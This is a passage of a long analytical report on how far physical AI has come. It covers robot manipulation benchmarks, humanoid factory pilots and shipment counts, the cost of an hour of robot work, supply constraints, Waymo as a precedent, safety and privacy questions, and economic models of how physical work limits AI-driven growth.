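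| Robot | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, using its whole body | Picking things up from a shelf 76.3%, from a table 68.4%, from the floor 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with a five-fingered hand | Unscrewing a light bulb 92%, tying a trash bag 44%, ziplock bag 40%, screwing in a bulb 36%, using a dustpan 32% |
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion 89.6%, sorting tools into sets 78.9%, general picking and placing 74.2% |

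Removing and inserting a light bulb is the most useful comparison because both tasks used the same robot and hand. The robot can remove a bulb by holding it loosely and turning, but to insert one it has to line up the threads and keep the bulb straight while turning. The grippers mostly did better than the five-fingered hand, but on different tasks, so we can't tell from these results which is better for a given job. The results fit Brooks's expectation that simple grippers will do most of the practical work for years.

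Better hands would not fix every failure. In a test Utomo describes, ER 2 planned the jobs and either Google's VLA or a human teleoperator carried them out. The success rate was 60.0% with the VLA and only 74.0% with the person. Unless the operators made many mistakes, bad plans and instructions must have caused a large share of the failures. Robots are also still far less efficient learners than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes, Google's Kanishka Rao said in The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026).

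Google followed this with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. Infobae reports that on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette, its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, and it was 20% to 30% faster. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates. Even if the new model had doubled the old one's score for screwing in a light bulb, it would still fail 28% of the time, and few people fail that often.

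### PhAIL

Developers usually choose their own tests, so outside measurements are valuable. Positronic Robotics runs PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard), a test on real robot arms. According to Robotics and Automation News, it uses measures familiar to factory managers, such as items moved per hour and average time between failures.

The robot has to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. Every model controls the same arm with the same two-fingered gripper, and has 30 seconds per item. A scheduler picks the next model at random, and the operator, who doesn't know which one is running, can intervene only to stop the robot if it does something unsafe. Positronic publishes video of every run. These precautions matter because other tests have had trouble with fairness. On RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models, some teams that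 signed up to judge often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

The first results came out in March 2026, in *Introducing PhAIL*.

| Who or what did the work | Items an hour | Share of items moved in time | Time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using their own hands | 1,331 | 100% | |
| Person teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
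| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

The best model worked at about 5% of the speed of a person using their hands. The two human baselines help to divide up the blame. A person was about four times slower when operating the robot than when working by hand, and the best model was about five times slower than that person. Hausman's argument that remote-controlled robots prove the hardware is good enough is therefore only partly right. Better software on this arm could make it five times as fast, but even then it would move only a quarter as many items as a person at a table. (Some of that loss is due to the awkwardness of teleoperation, which a robot working by itself might avoid.)

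Small changes to the setup also made the models perform worse. When the testers moved the outside camera so that one bin blocked its view of the other, the share of items that GR00T moved fell by 22 percentage points. A video filmed with the camera on the side with a clear view would not have shown this weakness.

Arkhangelskiy, who founded Positronic, later compared the models with 396 runs by human teleoperators. His measure combines speed with reliability by averaging the time per item and counting any item the robot loses for good as 240 seconds. A robot that placed half its items in 15 seconds each and lost the rest would average 127.5 seconds. The teleoperators averaged 10.5 seconds and the two best models averaged about 77, which is about seven times as long.

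Even with this much data, Arkhangelskiy could not tell which of the top two was better. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 led when he compared each object with the human times and averaged the results, and ACT was the most likely to beat a person to any given item. A company could advertise its model using whichever measure ranked it first. The models could also have done better with more careful training. Positronic trained each one with its standard recipe on the same 13 hours or so of demonstrations, but a company that planned to use one would adjust the training for the job.

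By November, one robot model on PhAIL was faster than a person operating the robot remotely, with 3.08 successes a minute to the person's 1.83. But it succeeded only 71.2% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the person. If those percentages count individual attempts, the robot failed about every 48 seconds and the person about every ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, was slow but succeeded 64.1% of the time. That is much better than the language models did in Anthropic's kitchen tests, although moving things between bins is easier.

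The November figures can't be compared directly with the ones from March. The teleoperator's 1.83 successes a minute come to 110 an hour, a third of the 330 in March, so the task or the way of counting must have changed. The increase in the robot's figure from 64 to 185 an hour therefore doesn't show that its rate tripled.

### Two car factories

Humanoids have also done real production work at BMW and Mercedes-Benz. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure said in November 2025 that they had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour, which went into over 30,000 cars. The company's goal was to place more than 99% of parts correctly, with no interventions during a shift. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts. Figure also found that the forearm was the part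 most likely to break, a kind of failure that a short software test would miss.

The Mercedes-Benz pilot is newer and used a general model. According to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*, employees had taught Apollo humanoids by teleoperating them, and in March 2025 the company was moving on to autonomous operation. By November 2026, Apollo 2 was working with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Infobae reports that the robot takes metal brackets from bins of loose parts and puts them in trays in the order each car needs, and that it corrected gaps in the trays by itself.

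Apptronik, which makes Apollo, says the models improved a lot with a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory. Mercedes-Benz has invested in Apptronik, so both companies have a reason to present the pilot favorably.

Google's 96% success rate for this work is high for a humanoid, but it could be per bracket or per tray. If it is per bracket, a tray of 20 would be entirely correct only 44% of the time, and workers would have to check every tray. If it is per tray, the robot is placing about 99.8% of brackets correctly, and only one tray in 25 would need fixing.

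## How fast can robots be built, paid for and accepted?

The humanoid robots that sort brackets for Mercedes-Benz do one job in two plants. Before robots like them matter much outside factories, companies will have to make millions of them, cheaply enough that using one costs less than paying a worker, and ordinary people will have to be willing to share a room with one.

### More humanoids than work for them

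Most robots are still industrial arms. Factories were using 5 million robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and about 38,500 in the United States, the second-largest market. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9% growth a year, the number in use doubles about every eight years, much more slowly than the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect at the start of an industrial explosion.

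Humanoids are multiplying much faster, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. Four organizations have published counts for the first half of 2026.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 worldwide (AgiBot 8,400, Unitree 5,900) |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide (AgiBot about 9,700, Unitree over 7,000) |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, China | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
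| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, China | Over 40,000 from China |

The two lower counts come from market research firms, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Both firms found that shipments had roughly quadrupled in a year. The higher counts come from Chinese industry groups, which have a reason to prefer large numbers, and appear in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

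Far fewer humanoids do paid work. The robotics federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions, or to companies that wanted them to record training data. Carmakers were each testing a few or a few dozen. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who thinks customers installed about 20,000 in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment.

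Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in early 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint, however, expects these uses to overtake entertainment, research and data collection only over the next five years. The two firms may classify buyers differently. For example, a car plant that buys humanoids to record training data is an industrial customer, even if the robots do no production work.

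For now, makers can build humanoid robots faster than customers can find work for them. Agility Robotics gives the clearest view of what customers pay for, because it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November and had to publish its accounts. According to da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, it lost $138.1 million in 2025 on revenue of about $1.78 million. More than half of that revenue reportedly came from selling five robots to one of its own investors. In the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total, about as many as 31 full-time employees work in a year.

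### Tesla, 1X and a $3,000 robot

In its October report to shareholders, Tesla described its Fremont factory as being in "initial ramp" for Optimus but did not say how many robots it had built. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first robots go to an internal program called Optimus Academy, where they collect training data before Tesla gives them factory work. Most of the production line is in place, and Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that it can make a million robots a year. That is more than the total number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center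 Stage*.

1X planned to ship the first NEOs to customers in 2026. In November, SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that the factory was making robots but no customers had received one yet. Buyers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. 1X says it sold its first year's production, over 10,000 robots, in five days. But Mielnik puts the deposit at $200, so 10,000 customers have paid about $2 million toward robots worth $200 million, and many could still change their minds.

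Cheaper machines have already reached Chinese homes. PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots in October at a starting price of about $3,000 and had made 10,000 by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. It made the second 5,000 in two weeks, a rate of about 130,000 a year, while 1X can make 10,000 NEOs a year. However, the article describes personal robots as companions and assistants and gives no example of one doing housework. A company can evidently make small home robots cheaply and quickly if they don't need to be very dexterous.

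### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot is a good buy if it does a job for less than a person would charge. Leaving out repairs and electricity, the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is

cost = (price ÷ working life in hours + supervisor's hourly wage ÷ robots supervised) ÷ speed

where speed is a fraction of human speed. Suppose a $20,000 robot works eight hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years. That is 7,200 hours, so the machine costs about $2.80 an hour. If one person on $20 an hour supervises ten robots, that adds $2. At a quarter of human speed, an hour's worth of human work takes the robot four hours and costs about $19.

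| Change to the example | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $19 |
| One person supervises 20 robots | $15 |
| The price halves, or the robot lasts twice as long | $14 |
| The robot works at half human speed | $10 |
| The robot works at human speed | $5 |
| One person supervises each robot | $91 |
| The robot works at 5% of human speed | $96 |

Speed matters most because doubling it saves as much as halving both the robot's price and the cost of supervision. The speed in the last row is roughly that of the best model in PhAIL's first test, relative to a person using their hands. At that speed, supervision alone would cost $40 for the work a person does in an hour, even if the robot were free.

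Supervision can also be expensive if each person can oversee only a few robots. NEO's first owners will rely on a remote employee for unfamiliar chores, and that employee can guide only one robot at a time. With a $3,000 robot, the hourly cost of the machine falls to 42 cents, and supervision makes up more than 80% of the remaining hourly cost. Cutting the robot's price further would then do little to lower the total.

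Homes also have the disadvantage of offering only a few hours of chores a day. A $20,000 robot that does two hours of housework a day for three years works 2,190 hours, so the work a person does in an hour costs about $45 when the robot does it. Factories can spread a robot's price over far more hours, which matters because some humanoids are expensive. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, though the sum may also include services. Such a robot might do an hour's worth of human work for $38 if it ran almost nonstop for five years, but the same work would cost $175 if the robot ran for only 7,200 hours.

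Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks assumes that it works as fast as a person and needs no supervision. At a quarter of human speed, and with $2 an hour of supervision, it would save its owner $5.50 an hour instead of $30 and pay for itself in seven and a half months. Most factory owners would still welcome that. But the robot would have to work around the clock for all that time without breaking down, which is a harder requirement to meet.

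### Ten thousand parts

Musk said in October that Tesla still had to get about 10,000 components and production details right. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), in Russian, also lists the robot's hands and limited supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets among the unsolved problems. Infobae reports that Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed.

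A production line can stop because a single part is missing. If a robot had 10,000 parts, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of being out of stock on a given day, at least one would be missing on 63% of days. Car companies have the same problem, but they have spent decades finding second suppliers and keeping spare stock.

Production of motors and gears would have to expand the most. The humanoid in Anthropic's simulated tests had 29 joints, while an industrial arm typically has six. With one motor per joint, a million humanoids a year would need 29 million motors and their gears, compared with about 3.6 million for all the industrial robots installed in 2025. Good hands could more than double that number, since the robot hand in NVIDIA's *EgoScale* experiments has 22 joints, or 44 for a pair.

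Small, powerful motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. 1X produces its own motors, batteries and transmissions to avoid relying on Chinese suppliers, but a company that makes its own motors still needs a source of magnets. Chinese robot makers are less exposed to a supply cutoff because, according to Tao and Zhang, China's industry covers everything from chips to complete machines. They also shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in early 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count, so a trade dispute could delay American robots by years without much delaying robots in general.

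Battery supply is less of a constraint on robots than on cars. Tesla said in October that battery supply was still limiting its car production, according to ETV Bharat. But a car battery holds around 75 kilowatt-hours and a humanoid's perhaps two, so the cells in one car could supply more than 30 robots. Short running times do raise costs, though. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for one works 16 hours a day, so its owner needs 50% more robots, or spare batteries, to cover a full day.

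Robots also need computers. NEO carries an NVIDIA processor, and Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip in Optimus around April 2027, according to Tesla Mag. These computers need memory chips, which AI data centers also buy in enormous quantities. Tesla is building its own chip plant, Terafab, partly to supply its robots, but construction has only just begun.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

Driverless cars are the only embodied agents that have gone from early promises to a large public service. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction and eleven after the project began.

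| When | Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 |

The figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* and InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Waymo's rides grew fivefold in each of the first two years, then only about doubled in the next 19 months. eWeek had calculated that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026 at the earlier rate. The latest figure may be somewhat out of date, since *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

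Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, and will also need more remote staff (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At half a million rides a week, the 4,000 cars average about 18 rides a day each.

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record. Waymo (2026) compared 220 million driverless miles, up to March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that set off an airbag, whoever was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outside researchers have reviewed its methods, according to Quartz (2026). The cars drove only on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare separately. At the American average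 of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had two or three over that distance.

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, which helps explain how such a safe service could get into trouble on freeways. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around police cars deliberately slowing traffic. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026, in Bulgarian) reports that California then barred Waymo from its freeways and the company suspended paid freeway rides in every market. Similar incidents had happened in May. Even after 17 years of work, unusual situations could still shut down part of the service within days.

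If household robots took as long to develop as driverless cars, counting from the founding of Physical Intelligence in 2024, the first service without human operators would open in about 2035 and there would be a few thousand robots by 2041. Those dates would fit Brooks's and Holson's views fairly well. The starting date is arbitrary, though, and today's developers have far better AI than Google had when it began work on driverless cars in 2009.

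### Kitchens and streets

A household robot has some advantages over a self-driving car. It moves slowly, and when it can't handle a situation it can usually stop without anyone running into it. Most of its mistakes do minor damage, such as breaking a plate, rather than killing someone. It can also start with two or three chores and add others later, whereas a taxi has to handle everything it meets on the way.

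But most chores depend on manipulation, which is harder than navigation. Waymo can map a street once for all its cars, while every kitchen is different and its contents move. Home robots would also be harder to service. Waymo's cars return to depots where staff can clean and repair them, but a home robot would break down in its owner's home, away from any repair staff. Tesla has met a mild version of this problem with its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel. Musk said the company was being cautious about selling it because owners would need software tools to rescue a car that got stuck.

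The economics favor cars even more. A robotaxi replaces a paid driver and earns money on 18 rides a day. Most housework is unpaid, so a home robot usually wouldn't save a household any wages to offset its price. That may be why Unitree's founder expects commercial services to adopt robots before homes or industry.

Proving that a robot is safe may also be harder in homes than on roads. Waymo could show its safety advantage over human drivers because police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. Nobody has a comparable count of how often people hurt someone per hour of cooking and tidying, so a robot maker with an excellent safety record could still lack a human rate to compare it with.

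### Safety standards

The main international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066, limits how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. A simple model treats the part it hits as a spring:

peak force = speed × √(m × k)

Here k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and m combines the moving mass of the arm with the mass of the body part (m = 1 ÷ (1/arm + 1/body)). Suppose the limit for a blow to the chest is 280 newtons, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass could then travel at up to 0.63 meters per second, and one with 2 kilograms at up to 1.28, about twice as fast. Light arms are safer around people, and they also make a robot cheaper to use there, because they can move faster and speed has the largest effect on cost.

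The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) designed its AIR humanoid this way. The motors sit in the torso and pull light arms by tendons, and the robot rolls on wheels. The company designed it to meet ISO/TS 15066 and plans to get CE marking in 2027, which it needs to sell the robot in the European Union. An operator controls AIR at the start of each new job and typically hands over to the robot within a month.

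Low weight also helps with Brooks's concern that a walking robot could fall on someone, which limits on arm force don't address. NEO is 168 centimeters tall and weighs 30 kilograms, so if its center of mass is halfway up, a fall releases 30 × 9.8 × 0.84 = 247 joules. That is about a third of the energy of an 80-kilogram robot 1.8 meters tall. NEO also has a soft body, but it could still hurt a toddler. 1X has also blocked NEO from cooking at first, which avoids burns and fires but removes one of the chores that people would most like to give away.

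### Privacy and liability

When a 1X employee in the United States takes over a chore that NEO can't yet do, the employee sees the owner's home through the robot's cameras. According to SMARTmania, 1X promises that employees can connect only with the owner's permission and that lights on the robot's ears change color during the session. The company also promises that software blurs people and that owners can put rooms off limits.

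These rules prevent the worst abuses, but blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. Owners can also refuse to share data, but 1X's chief executive expects people who buy in 2026 to provide it, because the company needs recordings from real homes to make NEO more independent. The first owners will therefore give up more privacy than later buyers and get a less capable robot. They can avoid having a stranger operate NEO by doing it themselves with a virtual-reality headset, but many would rather do the chore by hand.

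Remote control also makes it harder to decide who should pay when something goes wrong. Waymo owns and runs its cars, so an injured person knows which company to sue. If a home robot scalds a guest, the fault could lie with the maker that trained it, the owner who chose the chore, or a remote employee who may have been moving its arms. Recordings could show who was in control, but only if the company keeps video from inside the home.

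Insurance might turn this into an ordinary cost if accidents are rare enough. If one working hour in 10,000 led to a $20,000 claim, cover would cost $2 an hour, as much as the supervisor in the earlier example. A robot working two hours a day would cause a claim about once every 14 years. With one in each of a million homes, there would be 73,000 claims a year, and regulators might well act long before insurers became unable to pay.

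### Three billion humanoids by 2060

Bank of America's analysts forecast 3 billion humanoids by 2060 and expect most of the growth in homes to come in the 2040s. This is one estimate, from a bank that advises investors, and forecasters disagree even about the next few years. The Straits Times reports that the bank expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030.

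The bank's figures imply that shipments will nearly double every year until 2030. If shipments grow smoothly, the world will have about 2.4 million humanoids by the end of 2030. To reach 3 billion, that number would have to grow 1,240-fold over the next 30 years, doubling about every three years. That is much slower than an industrial explosion, but much faster than the number of industrial robots is growing today. If each humanoid lasted ten years, keeping 3 billion in use would require factories to make 300 million replacements a year, more than three times the number of cars and trucks the world makes now.

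That many humanoids would be plausible only if they suited ordinary households. Suppose a home robot cost $10,000 and did two hours of chores a day for three years at half human speed, with one person supervising 100 such robots. Housework that takes a person an hour would then cost about $10, which is less than most cleaners in rich countries charge. Compared with the earlier example, the price would have to halve and the speed double, which both seem achievable within a decade or two. Supervision would also have to fall tenfold, which depends on robots finishing their chores without help almost every time.

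## How much of what AI could do requires a body?

Even if good home robots don't arrive until the 2040s, AI could change a great deal before then, because many of the things it could do need little or no physical work. A mathematical proof needs only a computer. New drugs, materials and proteins start as designs on a computer, but somebody has to make and test them. Building, farming, care and repair are mostly physical work, which software can plan but can't do.

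OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution shows how far AI can get on computers alone. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to run an experiment to test it. But people had to build the data centers, and most proofs change nothing outside mathematics until someone finds a use for them.

Physical work includes more than manual labor. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, count surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical, because the person doing them has to be in the room. For example, a software agent couldn't separate two fighting children, even if it could write an excellent lesson.

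### Which designs bind?

Protein design is an example of work that falls in between. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models designing minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. A minibinder might, for example, block PD-L1, a protein that some cancers use to evade the immune system.

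GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the attachment site marked on each, and wrote code that generated protein shapes to fit those sites. A specialized biology model proposed an amino acid sequence for each shape, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

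The results varied a lot by target. The last column below assumes Onava tested the same number of candidates, about 64, for each target.

| Target | Designs that bound | Designs to test for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 10 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 23 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 38 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 63 |
| TrkA | 1 | About 190 |

The models could not pick out the 35 successes in advance. They can score designs on a computer, but OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that such tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug, since a protein that sticks to its target might still be toxic or break down before it reaches a tumor.

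Changing a protein that already works was easier. When OpenAI's models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their targets, 128 of 182 designs (70%) bound. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduced their training data. Two sequences made for the same new shape differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding, which is some evidence against simple copying.

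Better designs would eliminate some of the laboratory work, but not all of it. If designs for TrkA bound as often as those for IL-17A, Onava would need about 10 tests instead of 190.

### The bottleneck formula

The same problem limits what AI could do for the whole economy. Suppose thinking work makes up a share *a* of the cost of producing everything, and physical work makes up the rest. AI then makes thinking free and unlimited, while the amount of physical work stays the same. On one common assumption, output can rise to at most

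ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

times its present level. If thinking is 60% of costs, the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. For a much smaller change, take software, which Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) puts at about 2% of the American economy. Free software would raise output by only about 2%.

The formula comes from a production function, which gives the output that a certain mix of inputs will produce. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of one half, a 10% rise in the relative price of physical work leads companies to use about 5% less of it relative to thinking work. The production function is then

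output = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) ÷ P + a ÷ T)

where P is the amount of physical work and T the amount of thinking work. Both equal 1 today, so output does too. As T grows, the term a ÷ T shrinks toward zero, and if P stays at 1, output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − a). Most of the gain comes early. With *a* at 60%, ten times as much thinking raises output 2.2-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 2.46-fold. A robotics project behaves in the same way when AI speeds up everything except its physical tests.

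For other elasticities, the production function is

output = ((1 − a) × P^r + a × T^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/e

where e is the elasticity. An elasticity of one half makes r equal to −1, which gives the simpler version. Whenever e is below 1, r is negative, so T^r vanishes as thinking becomes unlimited. What remains is

ceiling = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(e ÷ (1 − e))

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if thinking is 50% of costs | 60% | 70% |
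|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 4 times | 6.1 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 39 times | 123 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

### How easily can thinking replace physical work?

The share of thinking work is easier to estimate than the elasticity. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of American workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that manual occupations receive about 30% of earnings. Thinking work therefore probably makes up about 60% or 70% of labor costs.

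Nobody has directly measured how easily thinking replaces physical work. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a typical estimate of how easily capital and labor replace each other in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labor more like a thinking one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labor. Kording defended the general idea in Penn Today, saying that until people move into cyberspace, "we kind of need actual stuff."

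Lower elasticities give much smaller gains. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI able to replace all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by only 19%. That matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, supports his view with the history of computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. This history is good evidence that increasing one input eventually adds little to output, but it's weaker evidence about AI, because AI can also do much of the deciding.

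Reaching a ceiling of 2.5 would still be a very large gain. At 2% a year, the American economy would take 46 years to grow to 2.5 times its current size, but less than nine years to grow by 19%.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. If robots did the physical work too and raised P tenfold, the formula's ceiling in the 60% case would rise from 2.5 to 25. Jones says that much faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the economy's weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, which means the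 model breaks down.

AI could also raise physical output without robots by inventing better physical methods, which the formula treats as fixed. An example would be a crane that lets the same crew lift twice as much. How fast AI could invent such methods depends on how much research relies on laboratories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work, with an elasticity of one, so there is no limit to how much extra thinking could speed it up. With no extra equipment or laboratory staff, making technology advance ten times as fast would take about 80 times as much thinking, compared with 22 times if research needed no physical work. If the elasticity were one half, technology in the same model could advance at most about 2.5 times as fast, however much thinking AI supplied.

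### People as AI's hands

AI doesn't need robots to act on the world if people will follow its instructions. In a small example of this, Onava's laboratory experiments tested designs that an AI system had produced. On a larger scale, Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch and advise each of them as they work.

The estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output comes from multiplying three gains: each worker becomes about twice as productive, organizations become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles. The product is 12, rounded to 10.

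The doubling in each worker's productivity looks high. The studies cited for it suggest that a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best one in 700, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Doubling everyone's productivity would raise the average worker above that level. Advice could teach a bricklayer a better order of work, but it couldn't provide a stronger back or ten years of practice. If advice closed half the gap between the average worker and one who produces 1.6 times as much, the average worker's productivity would rise by 30%.

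Davidson and Hadshar get their threefold gain from better management by comparing top firms with average ones. In the studies they cite, firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Some of that advantage comes from newer machines and better locations, which management can't quickly copy, and some comes from better workers, whom they have already counted as a separate gain. They seem to share part of this doubt, since they reduce the combined sixfold gain from workers and management to between twofold and fourfold when they estimate how fast factories could multiply.

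The United States has enough workers to double its manual workforce. Kording and Marinescu put 44% of American employment in manual occupations, so about four in five of the remaining workers would have to move into manual jobs. But without more machines, twice as many workers would produce only 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5) = 1.33 times as much, assuming that labor is roughly half the cost of physical production, as Davidson and Hadshar report, and that the elasticity of substitution between labor and machines is one half. A night shift would help, because it could use machines that now stand idle.

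| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Better-run organizations | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Total | 12 times, rounded to 10 | About 3 times |

A threefold increase seems more likely than a tenfold one. Even that would take time, because millions of people would have to learn new jobs and accept constant monitoring by a machine. Accountants might accept construction work at good wages but resist it if the pay was falling. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over thinking work, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. But if AI capacity doubles every six months, wages keep rising and then level off.

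### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic about science, without assuming that AI will have capable robots. The powerful AI he describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can operate existing laboratory equipment and give people instructions.

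He lists five things that would limit even this AI. First, the outside world restricts how fast it can work, since cells and animals, for example, take time to respond to an experiment. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are chaotic, so better reasoning would let AI predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws and habits, which he thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Fifth, AI can't break the laws of physics.

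Some of these limits should loosen with time, because AI could look for ways around them. It might develop cell tests that replace animal experiments, or help build a larger particle accelerator. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that Amodei still underestimates how many delays AI could shorten or avoid.

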